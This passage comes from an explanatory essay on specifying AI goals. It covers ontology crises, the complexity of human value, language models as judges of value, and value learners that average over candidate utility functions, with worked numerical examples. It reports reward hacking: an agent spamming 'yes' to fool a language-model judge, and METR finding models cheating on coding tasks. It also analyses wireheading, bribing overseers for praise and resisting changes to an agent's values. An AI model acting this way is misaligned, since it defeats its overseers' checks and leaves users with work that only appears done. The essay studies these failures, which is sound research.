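Replacing the formula with a list of rules can also fail. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues that rules can conflict and that a list may not cover every situation. Even a single rule, such as never harming a human, gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone.

### Diamonds and a change of physics

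Perhaps a goal could avoid these problems if it were simple enough and contained no moral terms. Soares considers an agent whose task is to produce diamond. Its programmers have an atomic model of physics, in which they can measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This is very precise compared with a definition of happiness.

It works only while the agent's model of the world contains atoms. Suppose that the agent learns nuclear physics and adopts a model whose basic parts are protons, neutrons and electrons. The program that counted carbon atoms now finds none, so every outcome in the new model gets a score of zero. If the agent has a credence of 0.999 in the new model and 0.001 in the old one, the expected score of an act is:

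0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (diamond expected if the old model is true)

The first term is the same for every act, so the agent chooses as if the old model were true, even though it is almost certain that the old model is false. A chemist would say that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms in the new model, but somebody has to build the agent to work this out. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains.

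The problem goes back to *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which proposes a way to translate a utility function automatically from an old model to a new one. The method matches each state of the new model with a state of the old one, or with a probability distribution over several. It looks for the matching that lets each model predict the other's behaviour and observations as accurately as possible. The agent then gives each new state the utility of its old counterpart.

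De Blanc tested this method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. In the best result from ten runs, the method matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old inner ones. This gave the right-hand end utility 1 and every other position 0, as one would hope. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The two corridors also differ far less than classical and quantum physics do.

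Another option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which remain the same when its model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects this because the designer cares about the world outside, and such an agent could wirehead, manipulating its inputs instead of changing that world.

Even if "carbon" kept its meaning through every revision of physics, the goal would still omit everything else people care about. A person who asks for diamonds does not want all available resources turned into diamond. An agent with wider powers than the tic-tac-toe program needs a goal that covers everything it can affect.

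### Whether human value is complex and fragile

How often short formulas fail depends partly on what human values are like. Soares relies on Yudkowsky's 2011 thesis that human values are complex and fragile. They are complex if no simple principle generates all of them. They are fragile if getting one dimension wrong, such as having too little respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all the value otherwise available.

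Arbital's *Complexity of value* supports the first part with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake. The list is long, and most of its items seem to have no simple definition that a programmer could use. According to the article, however, nobody can establish the thesis for certain without first settling what moral claims are about.

Ord objects that the belief in complexity relies on moral anti-realism. Values that depend on human nature can inherit its complexity, whereas he thinks moral realism fits well with simple values. In a comment on Wei Dai's post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, he cites a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Another commenter replied that the split narrows to 42.5% against 38.2% among specialists in metaethics, and that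 realism is especially common among philosophers of religion. Ord answered that non-experts would still be wrong to be 95% confident in anti-realism.

Ord has a good case against near-certainty that value is complex, but the argument about omitted variables doesn't require value to be complex. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies even when people care about two things and the formula includes only one. Complexity makes an omission more likely because there is more to leave out.

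Fragility is a separate matter and depends on how values combine. Omitting one value loses all the utility only when the others are worthless without it. With improvements of 10 and no savings, the household has a utility of 1.00, about half the maximum of 1.94. If its utility were x × y instead, the same outcome would be worth 0, while an even split would be worth 25.

Wei Dai uses this distinction to suggest that a fairly simple goal might be enough. People have many values, but perhaps only a few could still benefit from more resources once an agent controlled a galaxy. An AI with just those few might achieve nearly everything people want. He notes that this works only if values add together. A value that multiplies the others has to be in the goal even if a small amount satisfies it completely. He is also unsure which of his own values would keep benefiting from more resources.

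### Searching less hard

All these failures occur when an agent pushes its score to an extreme. Soares says in a footnote that a system with "limited optimization", which pushes less hard, might not need such a precise goal, and he calls this a promising line of research.

In the household example, the agent gets the best result by stopping at exactly 5 units of improvements, but stopping anywhere between 1 and 9 leaves the household better off than it was at the start. The agent's designer could therefore use the short formula with only a rough idea of the limit. Developers who optimise a language model against a reward model, a network trained to predict people's ratings, also see quality rise before it falls.

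A limit on the score does not limit how the agent reaches it. Soares gives the example of a machine that has to find a cancer cure that does not harm the patient. The machine could stop as soon as it had one, but nothing in its goal rules out stealing the resources for the research or kidnapping people as test subjects. A weaker search would have to avoid such methods as well as extreme results.

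## Whether language models have removed the difficulty

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Nobody codes a definition of happiness into it, yet it can sensibly answer questions about happiness, such as which of two people is probably happier. Perhaps Bostrom's programmer, who had to define happiness in terms of memory registers, could now ask a model instead.

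This objection combines four claims:

- A model can judge ordinary cases about as well as a person can.
- A designer can use the model's judgements as an agent's goal.
- The goal stays right when the agent searches hard for the highest score.
- The trained system actually pursues the goal.

Most people in the dispute accept the claim that models judge ordinary cases well. They disagree about the other three claims, and they often misunderstand each other because "the AI understands what we want" can suggest any of the four.

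### From Davis's review to the present dispute

The objection predates the models. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) called understanding present-day human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". He also wrote that if an AI can understand human morality, it is hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality.

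Davis meant his rule about the disapproval of admirable dead people only as a minimum standard, enough to stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving anyone, and not as a complete theory of value. Bostrom hoped that a superintelligence might find a better morality than ours, but Davis thought this was dangerous. Davis would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided for itself what was moral.

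The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply argues that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. It also describes a problem of timing for programmers who want an AI to do what Gandhi would have wanted. If they write the goal before the AI exists, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code. If they wait and ask a finished superintelligence for the definitions, they need a reason to trust its answers.

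Language models offer a way between these options, because they learn concepts from text before developers train them to carry out tasks, and while they are still far less capable than a superintelligence. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later acknowledged that neither he nor his colleague Yudkowsky had predicted the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another writer's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

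Barnett (2023) discussed the views of MIRI's researchers in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. In his reading, they had considered it hard both to specify a function that reflects human values and to get an AI to care about that function. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first problem, and argued that they should therefore expect the whole task to be easier than they once did. Many readers took him to mean that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand people, which he had not said. A year later he blamed the confusion on his own careless wording.

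A similar misunderstanding arose over Pressman (2025). *Varieties of Doom* says that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent. As evidence, it cites Bostrom's passage about an AI that is told to make people happy and puts electrodes in their brains. In that passage, Bostrom writes that the AI may well understand that its programmers did not mean this, but that its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Readers objected in the comments that Bostrom says the opposite of what Pressman took from the passage, since he grants that the AI understands.

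Pressman answered that the timing of the AI's understanding is what matters. In Bostrom's book, the programmers write the goal first, and the AI learns what happiness is only later, when it is too powerful for anyone to correct. If a network has a good concept of happiness before then, the programmers can use it to specify the goal. This is a fair point about the order of events, but one reader replied that human brains have always had a good representation of happiness, and that has never been enough to get it into a program. Bostrom could have expected an early AI to have the concept and still doubted that anyone could use it.

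### Judging ordinary cases

Barnett takes an example from an essay by Yudkowsky, in which someone wishes for their mother to get farther from the centre of a burning building. The genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The person also wanted her alive and unburned, but specified only distance. A language model usually fills in such omissions. If someone asks it for help getting a person out of a building, it will not suggest throwing them from a window.

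Barnett claims only that GPT-4's moral judgement approaches that of an average person, and only for situations described in text. That standard is reasonable for the burning building, where nearly everyone agrees, but harder to apply where people disagree. MIRI made this point by comparing ethics with vision. Observers can easily tell whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but they disagree about moral theory and particular moral questions. A test of a model's ethics is therefore most informative about cases where people already agree, which least need a careful answer.

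Some critics doubt that a network's concepts resemble human ones, even when its answers are sensible. Pressman replies that different networks tend to learn similar features when they train on data about the same world, even if their tasks differ. Researchers can now translate between the internal representations of separate models without matched examples. This makes it less likely that a model's idea of happiness is completely alien, but it doesn't show that the idea is accurate enough to maximise.

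### Using the judgements as a goal

A model may understand something and still be useless as a source of goals, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett therefore wants a function that people can consult about the value of any outcome, and he expects that they will soon be able to get one by asking a model that handles images as well as text. A program of only a few lines could then describe an outcome to the model, ask for a score, and pass the score to an agent that maximises it.

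*Superintelligence 20* mentioned a similar scheme years earlier, in its notes on the chapter. The scheme starts with a system that understands human concepts and only answers questions. Someone can use it as a planner by repeatedly asking which action would best advance a goal stated in English. The notes add that this is not necessarily safe.

This procedure would avoid the problem Bostrom raised about programming languages, because the definition of happiness would be stored in the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. But the resulting function would not be an explicit utility function, because its designers would not have written it out and could not read it to check for mistakes.

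A language model used as a utility function would also score descriptions of outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. No description can cover an outcome's whole history, so someone or something must choose what to include. If a description of a household's budget leaves out its savings, a model with perfect judgement will still give the wrong score.

One of Pressman's critics also argued that researchers can see which activity inside a network tends to accompany a behaviour, but cannot extract the exact concept of human values. The critic added that they have no formal way to train a new AI to optimise a concept inside an older one. Asking the model for a score in words avoids the extraction, but the agent then maximises the model's answers, which may not match what the model has learned about people. Pressman claims only that the problem has gone from practically impossible to "merely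 tricky".

Developers now state goals in ordinary language, but they do not usually turn them into a utility function. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values it wants its Claude models to have, and it uses the document in training. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, but for most other decisions the model is meant to weigh competing considerations by judgement, without numerical weights. This is much closer to Davis's proposal than to a formula, because the reader must already know what words such as "honesty" and "harm" mean.

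### Whether the goal withstands a hard search

A judge that is right about almost every case can still be a bad goal. Suppose a model scores plans from 0 to 10 and is wrong about only one plan in 10,000. It gives each of these plans a 10, although they are actually worthless, and it never gives a sound plan more than 9. Someone who asks it to compare ten randomly chosen plans has about a 0.1% chance of including a bad one. An agent that compares 100,000 plans, also chosen at random, has a chance of

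1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

of including at least one. Because the agent picks the highest score, it will then choose a worthless plan. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases. The larger search is much more likely to find one of its errors, and an agent that deliberately looks for high scores may need far fewer attempts than one that draws plans at random.

Researchers can, for example, make an image recognition network classify a picture of an apple as a dog by adding a little carefully chosen noise, although a person would still see an apple. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. Pressman cites newer training methods that make networks much harder to fool. When researchers attack these networks, the changes to the pictures often make sense to people, as when a handwritten digit starts to look like a different digit. He takes this as evidence that networks can learn concepts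 close to ours, but acknowledges that the methods have not fully solved the problem.

Pressman also ran into the problem when he trained an agent by reinforcement learning, with a language model judging its results. The agent learned to write "yes" again and again, because this made the judge answer yes to whatever question it was assessing. The behaviour began as an occasional repetition of the word and grew because it earned reward. The judge presumably represented the meaning of "yes" accurately, but training led the agent to an input that the judge handled badly.

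These failures do not contradict Pressman's claim about Bostrom. He himself says that simple reinforcement learning against a language-model judge will "definitely" give bad results. In his view, the deeper an agent searches, the more its choices depend on accidental features of how the goal is represented. He would measure how much optimisation the representation can withstand, stop optimising before it fails, and improve it with new feedback before continuing. He also says that nobody has published a plausible plan for doing this, or at least not one that has attracted general attention.

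Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better-than-human moral judgement. He points out that Yudkowsky's essay about wishes concerns the judgements that "you would make", which suggests that the original standard was an ordinary person's judgement. This is a good reply to anyone who now says that only a perfect theory of ethics would count, but a weaker one to the problem of search. People judge most situations well because nobody has searched through millions of possibilities for one that would mislead them. An agent that maximised an ordinary person's approval could do that search.

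Davis's rule has a similar weakness. A commenter on *Superintelligence 20* suggested that if the designer identifies the admirable people through their biographies, the AI could rewrite the books. Another answered that a well-designed goal would refer to the people themselves, not the books. That would remove this loophole, but the designer would then have to get the reference right. A language model could help by interpreting the rule as its author intended, as long as the agent has no way to gain from a different interpretation.

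### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand its makers, so language models that understand people do not refute his argument. An agent acts on the goal it has, so if that goal is to maximise a measure of happiness, knowing that the programmers meant something else gives it no reason to stop. It may still use that knowledge, for example to predict when they will try to switch it off.

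In a comment that Barnett quotes, Soares recalls people arguing that an AI could learn what it needed to know about value by reading Wikipedia and observing some humans, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers do not show that it cares about maximising human value, but he disputes the suggestion that MIRI had only ever worried about making an AI care. In a 2017 talk, Soares compared a badly specified AI to the magic broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. The broom pursues its goal faithfully, but the goal leaves out other things Mickey cares about.

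These failures need different remedies. A better description of the goal would help with the broom, but not with a system whose training had given it some other goal. MIRI's reply to Davis gives a reason to expect that training might do this. A system with poor vision will fail at many tasks, so developers will notice and the system itself has a reason to improve, whereas poor ethics need not make a system less powerful, and a system that has acquired half of morality has less reason to acquire the rest.

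Developers do penalise bad behaviour, and their training can reward good conduct as directly as it rewards accurate predictions, provided they can observe and assess that conduct. The difficulty returns when a system does something its developers cannot assess, or learns to behave well only when it predicts that they will check.

Current models sometimes understand what users want but do something else. In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks and, when asked afterwards, acknowledged that this was not what the user wanted. In June 2026 METR reported cheating by a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such cheating refutes the idea that a system which knows what people want will automatically do it. It does not show that a model has a secret long-term plan, since training may simply have rewarded the model for passing tests by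 any available means.

Barnett can reply that such cases are exceptions. In his later restatement, he says that language models usually do what the user intended and do not follow instructions literally to a disastrous extreme. This is important evidence against the picture of an AI as a magic broom, but it comes from systems that mostly imitate and respond, and Barnett limits his claim to current models. An agent that plans further ahead and searches more widely could behave differently even if it understood English equally well.

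Pressman is hopeful for another reason. He thinks reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward without doing the intended task, appears so early and so often that developers will have to solve it before they can build useful general agents. He gives an 80% chance that such agents will avoid seizing control of their own reward, but warns readers not to take his figures literally. His argument is strongest for cheating that makes a product fail visibly. Developers have less incentive to fix a flaw that leaves the product useful and appears only in rare situations.

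An AI may also be safe without valuing the right outcomes. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that the motives that matter most are those that make an AI reject options for "rogue behavior", and that these apply mainly to actions, not long-term results. An AI that refuses to deceive or overpower people could be safe even if it ranked many outcomes differently from us. It would not need a utility function that was right about the whole future, but it would still have to recognise the forbidden actions and refuse them in every dangerous situation it met.

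### Hand-written code and exact scores

Nobody has written human values out in code, and language models have not made this any easier, but they have made it much less necessary. Barnett concludes that the complexity of value shows little more than that an AI has to learn human values rather than have them programmed in. He quotes a 2017 research agenda in which MIRI said much the same. Programmers can't plausibly write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but they can build a system that learns to recognise cats from examples, and MIRI proposed that an agent could learn values in a similar way. Bostrom's argument about memory registers therefore still rules out one method of giving an agent a goal, but it is no longer a strong reason to think the task is hopeless.

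Language models have done much less to weaken the claim that nobody can supply exact scores for every case. As the umbrella example showed, an agent that maximises expected utility needs the right gaps between outcomes' scores as well as the right order. A designer could try to measure a model's gaps with the holiday procedure, by asking what chance of a trip to Cardiff would be as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. The model would produce a number. It would also produce one for a choice between teaching two people to read and letting two others live to sixty, even though the people whose writing it learned from may have no settled view. These numbers may be wrong, and an agent that searches widely tends to pick outcomes whose scores are too high.

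Better models will probably reduce these errors, and an agent with limited powers may not need exact scores. But the designer of an agent that searches widely would do better to treat a model's answer as evidence about the right utility function than as the function itself. Three models, or one model asked in three ways, may rank the same outcomes differently, and the designer will still have to decide what the agent should do when the rankings conflict.

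## How an average over candidate utility functions works

Dewey's agent scores each option by averaging the scores that the candidate utility functions give it, weighted by the agent's credence in each candidate. When the candidates rank the options differently, this method can lead to a different choice than acting on the candidate the agent thinks most likely to be right, even in a small example.

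### Three candidates and three options

An agent has to choose between options A, B and C, each of which leads to one outcome with certainty. It has three candidate utility functions, U1, U2 and U3, and its credences in them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The example assumes that the candidates' scores are on a common scale.

| | U1 (0.6) | U2 (0.3) | U3 (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
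| B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7.1 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |

The average for B is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.1, which is the highest, so the agent picks B. The most likely candidate, U1, ranks A first, but choosing A over B gains only 3 points if U1 is right, and loses 8 if U2 is right or 5 if U3 is right.

The two methods choose differently over a wide range of credences. Suppose the agent's credence in U1 varies while U2 stays three times as likely as U3. An agent that averages picks B whenever its credence in U1 is between about 3% and 71%. An agent that follows the most likely candidate picks C when its credence in U1 is below about 43% and A when it is above. It never picks B, although B is the only option that does reasonably well whichever candidate is right.

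Following the most likely candidate takes less work than averaging, and it does little harm when one candidate has nearly all the credence or when the candidates mostly agree. In the comments on *Superintelligence 21*, a later post for the reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader argues that children do the same when they work out what someone else wants. The reader worries that an agent that averages would pursue one goal with part of its behaviour and a second goal with another part, without committing to either.

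This criticism would be fair for an agent that divided its effort in proportion to its credences, but it doesn't apply to one that averages scores. Suppose a fourth option, D, combines half of A with half of C and is nearly useless, like half a bridge beside half a tunnel. If D scores 1 under U1, 1 under U2 and 0 under U3, its average is 0.9, and the agent will not choose it.

### From rewards to a pool of candidates

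Dewey builds his agent by starting with one that maximises reward and changing what it maximises. Let h again be the agent's history so far, and a an action it could take next. Let H be a complete history, which begins with h and a and continues to the last step the agent plans for. A reward maximiser takes the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(H | h, a) × (total reward in H)

with the sum taken over all complete histories H. Because H includes the agent's own later actions, the agent has to predict those as well as what it will observe.

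Dewey objects that a reward-maximising agent always has reward as its goal, whatever the designer gives the reward for. Wireheading is one possible result. Dewey was concerned with the "ultraintelligent" machines that the mathematician I. J. Good had predicted would repeatedly improve themselves, and he expected that if such machines maximised reward, their actions would often conflict with people's goals.

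The next agent has a fixed utility function U in place of the reward. It takes the action with the highest value of

Σ P(H | h, a) × U(H)

Reward no longer matters for its own sake, but the designer now has to write out U.

Dewey therefore gives the agent a pool of candidates and a credence in each. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σ P(H | h, a) × [ Σ P(U | H) × U(H) ]

The outer sum still runs over complete histories. The inner sum runs over every candidate U in the pool, where U(H) is the score U gives to history H and P(U | H) is the credence the agent would have in U after everything in H had happened. The bracket is the history's average score. As the LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* points out, this formula is very similar to the previous one; Dewey only replaced U(H) with an average.

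In the formula, P(H | h, a) is a prediction about what will happen, which the agent can check against what it observes and improve by ordinary learning. P(U | H) links observations to values. The agent never observes a utility function, so it can't check this link in the same way, and the designer has to supply it. Dewey calls such agents value learners and says they can learn any initially unknown utility function, provided that we give them an idea of what counts as evidence about it.

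### One decision cycle

Suppose the agent in the three-option example can either choose at once or first describe option A to its owner and ask whether the owner approves. The owner will approve with probability 0.8 if U1 is right, and 0.3 if U2 or U3 is right.

The agent first calculates the probability that the owner would approve if asked, which is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the credences it would have after each answer. After approval, for instance, its credence in U1 would be 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. It averages the scores again using the new credences.

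| | Owner approves | Owner disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Credences in U1, U2, U3 | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.3, 0.525, 0.175 |
| Average for A | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Average for B | 7.05 | 7.175 |
| Average for C | 1.5 | 5.25 |

The agent predicts that it would choose A after approval and B after disapproval. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 8.0 + 0.4 × 7.175 = 7.67, while choosing B at once is worth 7.1. The agent asks if the loss in utility from asking is less than 0.57. It then adds the question and the owner's answer to its history and repeats the cycle with the new credences.

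The formula must use the agent's credences at the end of each history. If a programmer used its present credences throughout, the agent would still predict that it would choose A after approval, but it would value A at 6.0 instead of 8.0. Asking would be worth 0.6 × 6.0 + 0.4 × 7.1 = 6.44, which is less than 7.1, so the agent would refuse to ask even if there were no penalty for asking. Armstrong (2015) describes this mistake in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* and warns that it is easy to make without noticing. An agent that judges its future choices by its present values will generally resist any change to those values.

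### Summing over worlds

Armstrong writes the average in terms of possible worlds instead of histories. His agent takes the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(w | e, a) × [ Σ u(w) × P(C(u) | w) ]

The outer sum runs over all possible worlds w, and the inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions u. The evidence so far is e. C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility function, and P(C(u) | w) is its probability if w is the actual world. For each world, these probabilities must add up to 1 over all the candidates.

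A history in Dewey's formula contains only what the agent does and observes, but a world also contains things the agent never observes. The owner may approve of A sincerely in one world and out of politeness in another, and the agent may be unable to tell the two worlds apart. Dewey's formula treats them as one history with one set of credences, whereas Armstrong's can give each world its own set. u(w) can also be lower in a world where the agent breaks a vase without noticing, even though the agent's history is the same. Armstrong criticises Dewey for failing to distinguish such worlds.

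Armstrong uses P(C(u) | w) to describe how the designers have programmed the agent to connect facts with values, so he can call a utility function "correct" without assuming that moral facts exist. The designers could have programmed any connection, including a terrible one. The probabilities don't have to be 0 or 1, so an agent that knew every relevant fact about its world could still be uncertain about which utility function was correct.

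Bostrom gives an equivalent account in chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 21*, a value-learning agent might have a probability for each possible world and, for each world, a probability that a given set of values is correct. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value. In this account, the designers have to define, at least implicitly, what makes values correct. The post compares the agent to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what the friend needs, and who acts on a best guess while trying to find out more.

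### The average is itself a utility function

As long as the credences stay fixed, an agent that averages behaves exactly like an agent with one utility function. In the three-option example, that function gives 6.0 to A, 7.1 to B and 3.0 to C. An agent that had only those three numbers would also choose B.

The same is true of gambles. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the credences, then

Σ cᵢ × [ Σ P(o | act) × Uᵢ(o) ] = Σ P(o | act) × [ Σ cᵢ × Uᵢ(o) ]

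because the order in which we add the terms makes no difference. The left side averages the candidates' expected utilities, and the right side is the expected utility of the averaged function. For a coin toss between A and C, the candidates' expected utilities are 5, 5 and 0, which average to 4.5. Halfway between the averages of A and C, 6.0 and 3.0, is also 4.5. The agent therefore satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, describe the result as well known. A program that is uncertain about someone's utilities can give each outcome its mean utility and then use the standard methods for finding the best decision.

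Learning does not change this if we treat whole histories as outcomes. The bracketed expression in Dewey's formula depends only on H, so it is also a single function that gives each complete history one number. H includes the owner's answer, and the function gives a high number to histories in which the owner approves and the agent then chooses A.

Averaging changes what the designers have to do, but it doesn't create a new kind of preference. Instead of writing out the function that the agent maximises, they supply the pool and the rule for credences, and the agent calculates the average for whatever outcomes it considers. The agent's ranking of the options also changes with evidence. The owner's approval raises A from 6.0 to 8.0 and puts it ahead of B, without anyone rewriting the program. If the designers had entered 6.0 and 7.1 as the final values of A and B, the agent would have chosen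 B whatever the owner said.

The average is a utility function, so it can go wrong in the same ways as any other. If every candidate for the household budget omits savings, the average omits them too, and the agent will spend all the savings on home improvements.

### Estimating the sum without a list

A useful pool might contain far more candidates than any computer could store. Armstrong notes that the agent does not have to define or store each one if it can calculate or estimate the weighted sum.

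Suppose each candidate utility function for the household robot gives a value to each of the 300 objects and scores a state of the house by adding up the values of the intact objects. If each object has ten possible values, there are 10³⁰⁰ candidates. But the average score of a state is the sum of the intact objects' mean values, so the robot needs only 300 means.

This shortcut relies on the candidates being simple sums. When they are more complicated, the agent can sample candidates at random according to their credences and average their scores. Chajewska and colleagues use sampling as their general method for computing mean utilities. However, sampling can miss unlikely candidates. A candidate with a credence of 0.001 is absent from about 90% of samples of 100. Missing it makes little difference if its scores are ordinary, but if it gives one option an enormous negative score, most samples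 will make that option look much better than it is.

### Earlier versions in economics and medicine

Economists were averaging over utility functions long before Dewey. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed a theory of "adaptive utility" for people who are unsure of their own preferences. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) extends the theory and quotes Herbert Simon's observation that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese".

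Houlding gives the example of a shopper who has often eaten apples but never a banana. The shopper has several possible utility functions, one for each way they might feel about bananas, and assigns a probability to each. Houlding defines the adaptive utility of an option as its expected utility over these possibilities, the same average that Dewey uses. The shopper's true preferences stay fixed while their beliefs about those preferences change.

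Houlding notes that, for a single purchase, the best choice under the theory is the same as in ordinary decision theory for someone whose utilities equal the averages. The best choice can differ when there are several purchases. Suppose an apple is worth 6 to the shopper, and a banana is worth 9 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. The banana's average is 4.8, so the apple is better for one lunch. Over five lunches, apples are worth 30. Trying a banana on the first day and then sticking with the better fruit is worth 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × (2 + 24) = 33.6 on average. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe this kind of exploration as an investment that yields information.

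A little evidence suggests that people behave like this. Houlding reports a study by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households over three years. A model in which shoppers consider what they will learn from a new brand described the purchases slightly better than one in which they consider only the next purchase. Houlding is more sceptical of Cyert and DeGroot's claim that adaptive utility could explain the choices Allais described, because it could do so only if people learned something about their preferences merely from being offered two gambles.

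In medicine, the uncertainty is usually about someone else's utilities. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, consider pregnant women deciding whether to have a test for Down's syndrome. The tests increase the risk of miscarriage, the more accurate one by more. An outcome combines the type of test, the condition of the fetus, whether the pregnancy is lost, what the woman knows and whether she can have another child. This gives 108 outcomes, or 66 after removing the very unlikely ones. Interviewers could obtain utilities for only about ten outcomes an hour, so an interview covering all 66 would take more than six hours, and people's answers become less consistent as they tire.

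Chajewska and Koller's solution is to learn from other patients. They treat the utility of each outcome as a random variable, a quantity with a probability for each possible value, and estimate those probabilities from a database of earlier interviews. The database covered 51 women, who had each assessed 22 outcomes in two ways. For both sets of assessments, the best-fitting model divided the women into three groups, each with its own typical pattern of utilities. Chajewska and Koller warn that the database was too small to show the true structure of people's preferences.

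Chajewska and colleagues use such a model to advise a new patient. The program starts with the probabilities from the database and finds the best course of action for the mean utilities. It then estimates how much the patient stands to lose because her own utilities may differ from the mean. If the expected loss is small enough, the program makes its recommendation. Otherwise, it asks the question whose answer would most improve the decision, updates the probabilities and repeats these steps. Each question offers a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, as in the holiday example, but the program can stop before it finds the exact point of indifference.

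This program has the main parts of Dewey's agent, but its task is much easier. The right utility function belongs to a particular patient, who can answer questions about it, and the database shows what other patients' functions are like. The program needs to consider only a few dozen outcomes. An agent that acts in the wider world would need candidates that cover every outcome it might bring about, and no comparable database exists. Even in the medical case, the average depends on how the designers scale one person's utilities against another's. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier, who calls the average "expected expected utility", warns that decisions based on it are sensitive to such choices.

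### Why evidence about values is not a reward

*Superintelligence 21* compares a value learner with a reinforcement learner whose owner sometimes describes its actions as "friendly". The reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible, so it would gain from tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as a clue to something else that it cares about, so tricking the owner would only make the clue less reliable.

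Bayes' rule shows why a value learner gains nothing by bribing its owner for praise. Suppose the owner says "friendly" after 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones, and the agent thinks its last action had an even chance of being good. If it hears the word, its credence that the action was good rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Now suppose the agent has bribed the owner to say "friendly" after every action. The word is then equally likely after good and bad actions, so the agent's credence stays at 0.5. A reinforcement learner rewarded for hearing "friendly" would have gained from the bribe. A value learner may also do things it doesn't expect the owner to call friendly, if the rest of its evidence supports them.

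One commenter on the post objected that if the owner's words determine which actions count as positive examples, then forcing the owner to say "friendly" is a valid way to produce more of them. Another replied that saying the word makes an action a training example, but not an instance of what the agent is supposed to care about.

They seem to have different designs in mind. A program that only learns to predict which actions will be labeled "friendly" cannot distinguish good actions from actions that get the label by force. The reply works for an agent whose designers have told it how the label is produced, including that what a bribed or frightened owner says is not evidence about the action. A value learner's indifference to bribery therefore comes from its evidence rule, which determines which observations count for or against which candidates, and not from averaging alone. The agent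 may still find subtler ways to influence what it learns.

Dewey acknowledged that designing the pool and the probabilities is crucial, but he left both problems unsolved. If the designers in the three-option example swapped the owner's probabilities of approval, entering 0.3 for U1 and 0.8 for the other two, the agent would treat approval of A as evidence against U1. When the owner approved of A, the agent's credence in U1 would fall from 0.6 to 0.36, and it would choose B. The pool may also lack any function close to the right one. A reader of *Superintelligence 21* asked why we should expect to be able to produce a pool that contains an adequate candidate, and nothing in the formula makes this likely.

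## Choosing the candidates and the evidence that bears on them

Dewey's formula leaves the designers to supply the pool of candidates, the agent's starting credences in them, and the evidence rule. People disagree about whether this is easier than writing out one utility function. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post in the *Value Learning* sequence, a reader presents the dispute as an imaginary conversation. One speaker says that written goals fail because value is complex, whereas an instruction to learn people's values from data is short and can take in any amount of detail. The other replies that the instruction is longer than it looks, because it has to specify how to identify the humans, how to handle their inconsistencies, and how to infer goals from actions when many goals fit the same actions. A designer can get any of this wrong, just as with a utility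 function.

### How large to make the pool

The simplest pool is a short list, as in the three-option example. The agent can average over it quickly, and the designers can inspect every candidate. But each candidate is an explicit utility function, so the designers have to write out several instead of one. If the agent has wide powers, each will probably omit something.

A larger pool of candidates uses the additive form from decision analysis with unknown weights, so it contains every weighting of a fixed set of attributes, or "features". Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such a pool for tasks like driving, where it may be hard to specify exactly how to trade off the things that matter.

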